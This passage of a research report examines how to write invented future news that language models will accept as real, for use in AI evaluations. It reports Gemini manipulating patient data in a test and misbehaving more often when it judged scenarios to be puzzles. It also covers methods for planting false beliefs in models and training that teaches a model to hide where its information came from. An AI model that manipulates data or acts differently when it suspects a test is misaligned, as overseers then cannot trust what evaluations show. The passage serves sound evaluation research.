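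The starting score was also low by design. The organisers tried every proposed question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter, and the organisers chose the final 2,500 from them, according to Live Science. SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam. Some of the early rise may therefore have come from testing models that had not been used in the filtering.

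Testers make other choices that affect a score, such as how to count refusals and how much computing a model may use. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 9% of the questions in the exam. Its standing on various benchmarks was significantly lower when testers counted refusals as failures than when they let an older model answer in its place. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new index that combines nine tests, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest.

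Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can achieve. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to check and correct the exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. A model that knew the right answers would lose marks on those questions. If the highest score is *c* instead of 100%, the curve becomes *c* / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bt*))), and the forecast changes considerably.

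| Highest achievable score | Forecast for November 2027 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% |

Nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. Chemistry and biology make up less than a fifth of the exam, so their errors alone would lower the ceiling by only about five points, but other subjects have mistakes too. A reported score of 98% might make an informed reader suspect that the model had memorised the answer key, including its errors.

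By November 2027 newspapers may also have stopped reporting on the exam. Artificial Analysis replaced it in October 2026 with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which the best model scored 68%. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, so the overall score is the average of the two. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% and 58%, which average 68%. With 1,000 questions, the score from a single run must be a multiple of 0.1%, so an invented single-run result of 68.35% would be an error.

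A new version of a test can also lower scores without any model getting worse. Artificial Analysis made the physics test CritPt v2 by taking 70 questions and dropping the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. It would have scored about 84% on all 70 if it still solved the other 30. If an author extended the trend in the old scores but called the test CritPt v2, the invented scores would start about 12 points too high.

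### When a cautious number is wrong

Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026 were more often too low than too high, so a deliberately modest figure may also be wrong. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored a range of these forecasts in October 2026. The table gives some of the misses listed in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

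| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

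FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both. He had not expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030.

Todd gives two main reasons for the misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the fast and slow trends. He had also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4%, but on a logarithmic scale the equivalent rise is from 10% to 20%.

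The logistic curve avoids the second mistake. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, models solved under 2% of the problems, and by December 2025 the best score was 40.3%, according to Buntz. A straight line through 2% and 40.3% gives 67% for September 2026, while a logistic curve gives 88%, much closer to the actual 94%. This calculation was made in hindsight, on a single benchmark and from only two points, but it does show that 32% was far from a safe choice.

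An invented benchmark record is impossible if it is lower than one already set. By the end of 2025, the record on FrontierMath was 40%. A model with a training cutoff of June 2026 may well have learned that, and would have good reason to reject an article from December 2026 reporting a new record of 32%. An invented record should start from the highest score that could be in the model's training data.

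ARC-AGI-3 shows how little an author can learn from a few early scores on a new test. It puts AI agents into games they have never played and rates how efficiently they learn the rules. The best models scored under 1% when the test launched in March 2026. That summer Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and the next-best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

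An author who wanted a score for November could date those summer results to July and draw a logistic curve starting from 1% in March. A curve through GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% gives 41% for November, while one through Opus 5's 30.2% gives 95%, so a single model release changes the forecast by more than 50 points.

The actual results fell in between. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. An article could therefore have given either score for GPT-6.2 Astra that month and been right, as long as it described the setup correctly.

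Forecasts can also be too high. *Humanity's Last Exam* called it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score on the exam was still 48.4% in mid-February 2026. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too optimistic. Revenue has limits too, though they are less definite than a test's maximum score. According to Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's recent growth continued, its revenue would equal the world's output in early 2028.

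### The record of *AI 2027*

The best-known attempt to turn such trends into a dated story is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes the development of AI period by period from mid-2025, with specific scores, revenues and company valuations, and ends with superhuman AI. It draws on extrapolated trends, war games and expert advice. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They chose 2027 for the arrival of very powerful AI because it was their single most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

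AI 2027 was written to predict events rather than to convince a language model that the date had changed, but it had to solve the same problem as an archive of invented news. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its figures for 2025 with what had happened. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that a measure moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, the world had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

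| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to fix real software faults. The record was 72% at the time of the forecast, which predicted a rise of 13 points, but the actual rise was 2.5. Other forecasters surveyed also guessed too high, predicting 88% for the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%. An invented article from July 2025 reporting a score of 85% would have been wrong, but a model trained on data up to that spring would have had little evidence against it.

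The predictions without numbers did better. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them to be on pace, including that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find many users while specialised coding agents began to change programmers' work. They were grading their own predictions, but an outside review, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), also credited them with predicting the uneven success of agents.

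As more data arrived, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) revised the estimate of AI progress to 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Revenue had by then grown well beyond the scenario's forecast, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd, who counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

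Kokotajlo's forecasts for one milestone show how much a projected date can move. The milestone is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using it. At the start of 2026, his median date was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland used the same model and much the same evidence, but his interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

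In November the group changed its view again, after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%.

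Others think these projections overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Using OpenAI's internal data, Naam found that the length of real tasks AI could complete there grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the scenario or under METR's trend. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz largely accepts the shorter forecasts but warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the forecast dates.

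Naam's objection matters even to an author who trusts the benchmark trends. A projected score supports a story about that score much better than a story about mass unemployment among programmers, which depends on how quickly companies adopt the technology. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or total output by now, although they badly underestimated the benchmark scores.

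### Choosing a number, a range or a direction

How precise an invented article should be depends on what such articles normally report as well as on the width of the prediction interval. Nobody can predict next December's share prices to within 10%, but a market report without a closing level would look strange. So the author should draw an exact figure at random and make the point and percentage changes agree. For a series that changes slowly, it makes sense to print the usual number of digits and stay close to the last known value.

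A story about a model's release should give an exact benchmark score if it is set only a few months ahead. It should also include the version of the test and whether the model had tools, since real announcements often include these details and the score means little without them. Further ahead, the test may have a new version or people may have lost interest in it, so a precise score on Humanity's Last Exam would be hard to justify in a story set in 2029.

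Ranges work well for figures that are still uncertain on the article's date. A story dated December 2027 can report that economists expect growth of between 1% and 2.5% in 2028, as real newspapers do each winter.

Giving only a direction works best in background sentences, but it is more reliable for some series than others. The record score on an unchanged test can't fall, so "models have improved on the exam since last year" is very likely to be true, while "shares have fallen since last year" is about as likely to be false as true. The author can leave the market out of an article that doesn't need it. Otherwise, the direction has to come from the same draw as the closing prices in the rest of the set.

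## How models react to real and invented news after their cutoff

Models sometimes reject accurate news from after their knowledge cutoff, so a model could reject an invented report even if its author got every date, winner and closing price right. The explanations in models' responses give some idea of why they reject a report. Experiments with invented claims provide more evidence, although none of them tested anchored news.

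### Real news taken for fiction

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The model insisted that the year was still 2024. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that when Karpathy repeatedly tried to prove otherwise, the model suggested he was deliberately misleading it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that its training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. It accepted the date once it could look up current information.

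Web search did not always lead models to accept recent news as real. In February 2026, one user asked Gemini 3 Pro about current events and read the reasoning it wrote before each answer. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth as head of the Department of War, but its reasoning had treated the search results as possible satire or an alternate reality because they had 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice-president.

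The same user asked which language models were the most advanced. Gemini found articles about GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, and described them as speculative. When asked about Vance hosting a podcast from the White House, it decided that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing how it handled information from the future. Gemini counted the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a simulation.

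The user also asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. Gemini treated this as a possible request for a forecast written as news. It referred to an earlier search for scheduled events and planned to list them alongside whatever had happened. An author of anchored news would start to build a picture of 2026 in the same way.

Gemini's final answers were nearly always reasonable, so anyone who read only those would have missed the doubts.

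ChatGPT's best-known mistake of this kind concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by American forces on 3 January 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots the same question about it, including the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered that the capture had not happened and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media. The search service Perplexity also denied it, but Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

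This is weaker evidence than it seems. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when Columbia University's Tow Center asked it the same question two days later. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) therefore attributes the first answer to a failure to search. If that is right, ChatGPT had no article to reject. Its answer does show that, by default, it assumed nothing so dramatic had happened in the 16 months since its cutoff.

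People published all these exchanges because they were striking, so the exchanges can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen. Nobody seems to have measured how often a current model mistakes real news for fiction. The models in these cases date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The nearest measurements are of how often models decline to answer questions about events after their cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about events from a range of dates and found that this rate, measured from each model's apparent cutoff, ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But declining to answer a question about an unknown event is sensible, and it is a different behaviour from reading an accurate article and disbelieving it.

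Fact-checking tests give conflicting results even for the same model. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on the newest claims. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), it rose from 72.57% on claims made before the model's cutoff to 80.45% on those made after it, perhaps because some later claims concerned earlier events. These figures don't measure how often the model disbelieved true claims, because accuracy also falls when a model accepts false ones.

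### A simulated August 2026

Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run a simulated business, set its simulation on 10 August 2026, but OpenAI's interface was giving GPT-5 models the real date, 17 September 2025. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* reproduces reasoning in which GPT-5 mini noticed the conflict and considered asking the user whether to simulate from the later date. The model then began to comment on other features of the simulation, such as how simple it was to pay suppliers and receive deliveries.

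The company wanted to run exactly the same test on later models, so it could not use the current date each time. It picked a future date because a later model would probably recognise a past one. But by December 2026, the chosen date of 10 August will have passed, and a model trained on August's news would have more information about that day than the simulation contains.

More convincing news would not have helped Andon Labs much, because the contradiction came from a line of text it did not control. Someone from OpenAI replied that the company would consider letting developers override the date, but later wrote that this would not happen soon.

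A commenter on the post also predicted that finished models would usually have internet access, so a model without it would have reason to think it was still in testing. If evaluators supplied an invented internet, the model could search it for inconsistencies. The commenter expected the model to find many, since nobody in 2025 knew what the internet of 2026 would look like.

This problem grows quickly with the number of invented articles. A set of *n* articles contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could contradict each other, so 10 articles have 45 pairs and 100 articles have 4,950. Anchors remove some of the risk, because the date of the French run-off can come from the same calendar in every article. But they don't keep invented details consistent, such as a spokesperson's name or the number of arrests at a march.

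### Claims that researchers trained into a model

The best controlled evidence comes from attempts to make models believe false claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims of four kinds in *Believe It or Not*.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
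| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared three ways of implanting each claim. The first was synthetic document finetuning, or training the model on invented documents (40,000 here) that treat the claim as true. The second was editing the model's weights directly, which worked badly. The third was putting the claim in the system prompt. They had Claude write 20 prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best.

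Of these, the system prompt is the closest to showing a model invented news. Llama used the prompted claims in tasks such as writing code or making estimates, but it often abandoned them when a second model argued against them or when the researchers told it to answer from first principles. Claims implanted by training mostly survived both challenges, except for some egregious ones. Text in a prompt can therefore affect what a model does without convincing it, although most tests with invented news would not include an opponent arguing that the news is false.

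Even before any training, Llama's answers often agreed with the false versions of claims about events after its cutoff. The researchers explain in a footnote that they had started from newsworthy real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and that these tended to be surprising. In the false versions the events did not happen, which seemed more likely to a model that had no information about them. Another example is Indonesia joining BRICS in January 2025.

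What really happened could therefore look less likely to Llama than the alternative the researchers had invented. This fits the pattern in forecasting questions, most of which resolve "No". However, the comparison covers only the answers Llama gave. On open-ended questions about these events, the untrained model declined to answer half the time because the events came after its cutoff, and the trained model still declined 20% of the time.

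Slocum and colleagues also checked whether a claim's plausibility predicted how well the training worked. The untrained model's ratings of each claim, from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), were a fairly weak predictor. The probability it gave to the answer matching the false claim on multiple-choice questions was a better one, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most of their tests (*r*² near 0.6).

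An author who wants to know how plausible a model finds a story should therefore check the model's probabilities, if available, as well as ask its opinion. But there were only 24 claims, ranging from Indonesian diplomacy to a new law of gravity. A strong relationship across that range does not show that a model accepts a likely election result more readily than a slightly less likely one.

Other variations suggest that anchors might matter little in training. The researchers had Claude improve poor documents, some with unfilled placeholders for names, in different ways. Stating the claim more directly and making the documents agree with the invented world both helped a good deal, while making them more realistic helped much less. In a separate test, it made no difference whether the documents named real people and institutions, invented ones or none.

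Gemini reasoned about whether its search results were genuine, but a model in training does not reason this way about its documents. Real names and dates could still matter when a model reads articles and reasons about them.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a smaller Llama model to test whether the model represented implanted falsehoods differently from true statements. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods but none of those dated after the cutoff. So with enough training, an invented event that doesn't contradict what the model has already learned can look the same as real knowledge, at least to this kind of classifier.

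### Claims that researchers put in the prompt

Training a model separately for every invented future is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any claim placed between special tags in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about many false claims, placing each document after its claim in the tags. They then tested the model on claims left out of training.

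A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tags or prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

For claims about events after the cutoff, the new method did worse on every test than training a separate model. For each of the other kinds of claim, it came close to that baseline on rough estimates and on questions about the claim's consequences. Sutradhar and Roger attribute the shortfall to the model's lack of any information about the events, which leads it to treat the claim as coming from the prompt.

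For someone inventing news, this is less discouraging than it sounds. A model that writes "according to the article" may accept the article completely, just as a person who reads in a newspaper that a minister has resigned would, if asked, name the newspaper as the source. Writing that the article describes a hypothetical world, as Gemini did, suggests disbelief. The success rate treats these two responses alike, so it does not measure how often the model disbelieved what it read.

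When the researchers rewrote claims as news articles and policy documents, the success rate fell from 77% to about 40%. It rose to at least 69% after further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning its source. The researchers acknowledge that this reward may have taught the model only not to reveal where its information came from.

Many of the invented future events were also far-fetched. In one, the European laboratory CERN announces a "chrono force" that acts only on particles travelling at over 90% of the speed of light. In another, Jupiter's Great Red Spot disappears. A third has the actor Tom Hanks retire in February 2026 to run a pottery business, and gives his age as 67 instead of 69. The trained Qwen model accepted the Hanks story and added a location for the pottery. None of the published examples is a publicly scheduled event, so the experiment doesn't show whether one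 would have done better.

The results also provide little evidence about the strongest models. The largest model in the study, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the claims, but in at most 20% of cases did so without citing the prompt.

### The argument for anchoring

These studies make it possible to judge the main argument for anchoring, which runs as follows:

1. Models doubt news that they did not expect.
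2. Models expect events that were already scheduled before their cutoff.
3. Models will therefore doubt invented news less if it is built on scheduled events.

There is some evidence that models doubt unexpected news. Gemini cited the second Trump term as a reason for suspicion, and Llama tended to favour the less surprising version of recent history. But Gemini's reasoning also cited the 2026 dates, which would have appeared on unsurprising articles too. Qwen attributed events after its cutoff to the prompt because it had no information about them, a reason that would apply to likely events too.

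Whether it helps to anchor invented news to scheduled events depends on what models treat as suspect. If they treat unlikely events as suspect, a routine warehouse fire should cause no more trouble than a scheduled election. If they treat events absent from their training data as suspect, the election has an advantage because the data mentioned it in advance. If they treat anything dated after their cutoff as suspect, anchoring will not help.

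Research on documents that contradict a model's training suggests that other qualities may matter as much as expectation. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one. Seven models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. Models did this less often when the whole document was written fluently around the false claim. The paper's explanation is that the rest of an altered passage still fits the original name.

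An author who changed only the year and the winner in a report on the 2022 French election would run the same risk. The paper also cites evidence that models almost entirely stop relying on their training when they receive many passages supporting the same claim. A large, consistent set of articles might therefore convince a model with or without anchors.

Doubt may also have little effect on ordinary work. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) had models write text from data about Czech and Slovak subjects, some of it true and some false. The AI judge that agreed best with human markers scored the output from false data only 0.05 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. Another AI judge found a difference three to four times as large, which would still be small.

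There is much less direct evidence that models expect scheduled events, though they very likely do expect well-known ones such as French presidential elections. *LLMLagBench* seems to assume this, because it rejected questions about scheduled events as too predictable to show what a model had learned. When Gemini thought it had to forecast 2026, it looked for scheduled events first.

A model may know the calendar without connecting it to the current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried two methods of working out a model's current year from its factual knowledge, and neither gave a clear answer.

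A schedule also leaves the outcome open. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason as if at an earlier date. Under its marking rules, a model may state that an event was planned if people knew that at the time, but not that it took place or who won.

The outcome of a scheduled event can make a model suspect that the news is invented, as Gemini's doubts about the second Trump term show. The American election of November 2024 was scheduled years in advance, and most forecasts gave Donald Trump roughly an even chance. More than a year after the election, Gemini still treated his victory as a sign of fiction, though the same passage of its reasoning included other grounds for suspicion.

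Without a direct test, the conclusion is only a reasonable guess. It is best supported for stories about events that the model's training data described as upcoming, and least supported for stories about the results of those events.

### When expected news looks invented

Real news is full of surprises, so a set of articles where everything goes to plan may look invented. How much this matters depends on what the reader thinks invented news is like.

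Suppose a model reads articles about separate questions, each with a 90% favourite. In real news the favourite loses in 10% of them, but a cautious author lets it lose in only 1%. An article in which the favourite wins is then

0.99 / 0.9 = 1.1

times as likely to come from the author as from a real newspaper. One such article is almost worthless as evidence. Thirty in a row make the odds that the set is invented 1.1³⁰, or about 17, times higher. A reader who started at 50% would end up about 95% sure. A single upset has the opposite effect and divides the odds by ten, which is another reason to let some favourites lose, as a typical future requires.

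The result reverses if the reader expects invented news to be wild. If 30% of invented articles reported an upset, each upset would triple the odds that the news was invented. Gemini's reasoning seems closer to this, since strange reports led it to consider satire and alternate realities. No study appears to show a model doubting news because it was too predictable.

*Time-R1* (2025), a project to train a model to reason about time, includes a prompt for writing news from a future date that instructs the model to avoid extreme or highly unlikely scenarios. If many people use similar instructions, invented news will contain too few surprises, and future models trained on it could learn to recognize invented news by that shortage.

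The wording of an invented article may reveal that it is invented before the events do. Slocum and colleagues found that their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did. They suspect that one of their classifiers used this difference to tell implanted claims from real knowledge. An author can report a surprising result plainly, without having every witness call it stunning. Real newspapers often do the same, particularly once a surprise is a few days old.

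### What a suspicious model does

Evaluators worry that unconvincing news could cause evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They often assume that a model behaves better when it notices a test. If so, a contrived test would show the model's best behaviour.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that this does not hold reliably for Gemini. They gave it three sets of tasks that tempt a model to misbehave. The first set had 40 office tasks. In one of them, a clinic's patient records must be complete before an audit, but some data is missing. The second was a number-guessing game in which the model could look up the answer. In the third, an AI system at a fictional company learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to wipe the system.

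Another model read Gemini's full reasoning and marked the runs in which Gemini clearly thought the situation was artificial. In those runs, Gemini acted unethically only slightly less often than it did overall. But it misbehaved less when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation.

Sometimes the model expressed both views in the same task. It described one office task as a classic test of AI ethics, then called it an incredibly clever puzzle and manipulated the data.

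The researchers note that this is only an association. Gemini may have misbehaved because it saw the task as a puzzle, or something else in the task may have caused both. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably avoided unethical actions in all three sets, but the team had seen behaviour similar to Gemini's in at least one other model, Kimi K2.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem that directly altered models' awareness of being tested. The models' behaviour changed by different amounts and in different directions.

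This creates a problem for tests of date-dependent behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs whenever it believes the scenario, whatever the date. An evaluator shows it real news from today, which it always believes, and invented news from 2027, which it doubts half the time. If it misbehaves in only 2% of the runs in which it has doubts, because it suspects a safety test, the rate for 2027 will be

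0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

If it instead suspects a puzzle and misbehaves in 20% of those runs, the rate will be 15%. The model would seem to behave better or worse in 2027, even though the date itself had no effect. Since the error could go either way, the evaluator cannot correct for it by assuming that the model behaves better when suspicious. Using invented news for both dates would be fairer, because the model would have similar grounds for suspicion each time.

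Models can also become more suspicious during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one OpenAI model. Some safety training at least doubled evaluation awareness.

Reading a model's reasoning reveals only the suspicions it writes down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention a test. A model could likewise doubt an article from 2027 without saying so.

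## Measuring whether anchored news is convincing

Building news on anchors takes time, so an evaluator needs to know whether it makes a model more likely to accept a later date. Without a direct test, the nearest evidence is research on how closely invented news resembles real news, how well models extract facts from it and how easily detectors recognise machine-written text. News could do well on any of these measures without convincing a model.

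### Comparing invented news with what happened

The closest published test is in *Time-R1*. Researchers at the University of Illinois trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reason about dates, then had it invent news for August 2024 to February 2025. They compared the results with *New York Times* articles from those months.

The researchers also trained the small model on invented news, so that it could learn to date events from those seven months without seeing any real articles from them. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the invented articles. In each prompt, the researchers gave it three real headlines and summaries from May to July 2024, all from one section of the newspaper, and asked for six new ones for a given later month. The sections kept roughly their usual shares, such as 20.8% for foreign news and 16.5% for business. The researchers did not score these articles for realism.

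Eight models wrote the articles that the researchers did score. In each prompt, the researchers gave the model a month and a subject, such as politics or technology, and asked it to work out where current trends would have led by then. They supplied no calendar of scheduled events, so the articles were based mainly on extrapolation. For each model and month, they kept 40 articles that differed from one another, five on each of eight subjects.

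They then used a small language model to turn every article, real or invented, into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the texts are. The score for a month is the average maximum similarity:

AvgMaxSim = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ maxᵣ cos(*g*ᵢ, *r*).

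Here *g*ᵢ is one of the *N* = 40 invented articles, and *r* runs over all the real articles from the same month. Each invented article's score is its similarity to the closest real article, and the final result is the average of the 40 scores.

| Model | Average | Lowest month | Highest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | 47.12% | 45.81% | 48.40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.46% | 45.29% | 49.64% |
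| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.59% | 45.83% | 49.78% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 47.66% | 46.89% | 48.77% |
| Time-R1, later training only | 47.93% | 46.05% | 50.69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.96% | 46.21% | 50.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.81% | 46.85% | 51.77% |
| Time-R1, full training | 48.90% | 47.75% | 50.81% |

The eight averages differ by less than two points, while DeepSeek-V3's score varied by almost five points from month to month. Full training raised the small model's average by 1.24 points. This gain is small but probably real, because the trained model beat the untrained one in all seven months. If the two were equally good, that would happen by luck only once in 128 tries.

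It is hard to say whether 48% is a good score, because the paper gives no baseline from real news of another month. Suppose real articles from August 2023 also scored 48% against those from August 2024. The models' articles would then be no closer to the news of August 2024 than year-old newspapers were. An evaluator could also set an upper limit by scoring another newspaper's articles from the right month, and then calculate

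(invented news − real news of another month) / (real news of the same month − real news of another month).

A result near 0 would mean that the invented news was not specific to its month. Every comparison would need the same number of real articles, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a close match.

The score also depends much more on an article's subject than on the outcome it reports. An article from November 2024 announcing that Kamala Harris had won the American presidency would probably score well, because it would share most of its vocabulary with real reports of Donald Trump's victory. Its closest match might even be a pre-election profile of Harris. This is only partly a flaw, since a model that has no information about the result can accept the wrong winner.

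A bigger problem is that the score rewards articles that could belong to almost any month. For January 2025, the trained model wrote "Global Tech Stocks Face Pressure as AI Innovations Begin to Shape the Market". The paper matches it with the real headline "China's A.I. Advances Spook Big Tech Investors on Wall Street" and reports a similarity of 67%, far above the average. The invented article mentions neither China nor the new competition that alarmed investors.

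Another of the project's tests is better suited to anchors. The researchers asked models to name the month of a real headline and summary. An answer *m* months off scored e^(−0.1*m*), plus up to 0.1 for following the required format. The fully trained model averaged 0.778, equivalent to a constant error of about four months, and the untrained model averaged 0.604, equivalent to about seven. The trained model's score slightly overstates its accuracy, because the researchers chose the version that did best on the test questions.

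One headline described how the Olympics had lifted France from its gloom. The trained model reasoned from the four-year cycle of the Games and correctly dated the headline to August 2024. An evaluator could remove the dates from invented articles and ask a model to date them. If the anchors work, its guesses should be closer to the intended month for anchored articles than for unanchored ones.

### Writing stories from forecast facts

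In *Beyond Known Facts*, Amalvy and Huang (2026) predicted the facts before producing any text. They started with about 1.6 million dated facts from YAGO 4.5, a database derived from Wikidata, such as the day a footballer joined a club. A forecasting program called TLogic found rules in past sequences of facts and used those rules to predict new facts for each day of 2026.

A filter then rejected predictions that broke the database's schema, which defines what kinds of things each relation can connect. For example, it would reject a prediction that the city of Taipei had become someone's doctoral adviser. Finally, Llama 3.3 70B wrote up the remaining 4,209 facts in newspaper style, singly and in groups of two to four. All the writing cost $9.88.

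The schema removes impossible facts but not unlikely ones. In tests on known facts, TLogic included the right answer in its first ten suggestions only 43% of the time. That was accurate enough for the researchers, who only needed the facts to be plausible. Many of the predictions are about people joining or leaving teams, or receiving awards. Such stories would make good background in an invented newspaper, but few would help a reader work out the date.

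Errors also arose during the writing. The researchers checked 50 longer texts by hand and found that nine were not fully consistent. One of their published samples, dated Friday 2 January 2026, is titled "Mid-Week Sports Updates" and reports events of 6 to 10 January in the past tense. An author who starts from valid facts therefore still has to check the finished article.

Amalvy and Huang tested whether models extract facts less accurately from news they can't have seen in training. Llama wrote the articles about both the invented events and real events from 2022, so both sets came from the same model. The researchers then swapped the years, dating the real events 2026 and the invented ones 2022. The table shows how accurately Mistral-7B, a small model, extracted single facts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

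| | Dated 2022 | Dated 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 67.87 | 65.85 |
| Invented events | 64.72 | 61.88 |

Changing the date from 2022 to 2026 lowered the score by 2.0 points for real events and 2.8 for invented ones. Replacing real events with invented ones lowered it by 3.2 points under 2022 dates and 4.0 under 2026 dates. The date therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the six-point difference between real events dated 2022 and invented events dated 2026.

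The effect of the date disappeared in texts with several facts, and it was not statistically significant when Mistral was part of a more elaborate system. A model can also extract a fact without believing it. But the swap is a good way to separate the effect of a date from the effect of the events reported under it.

### When the writer already knows what happened

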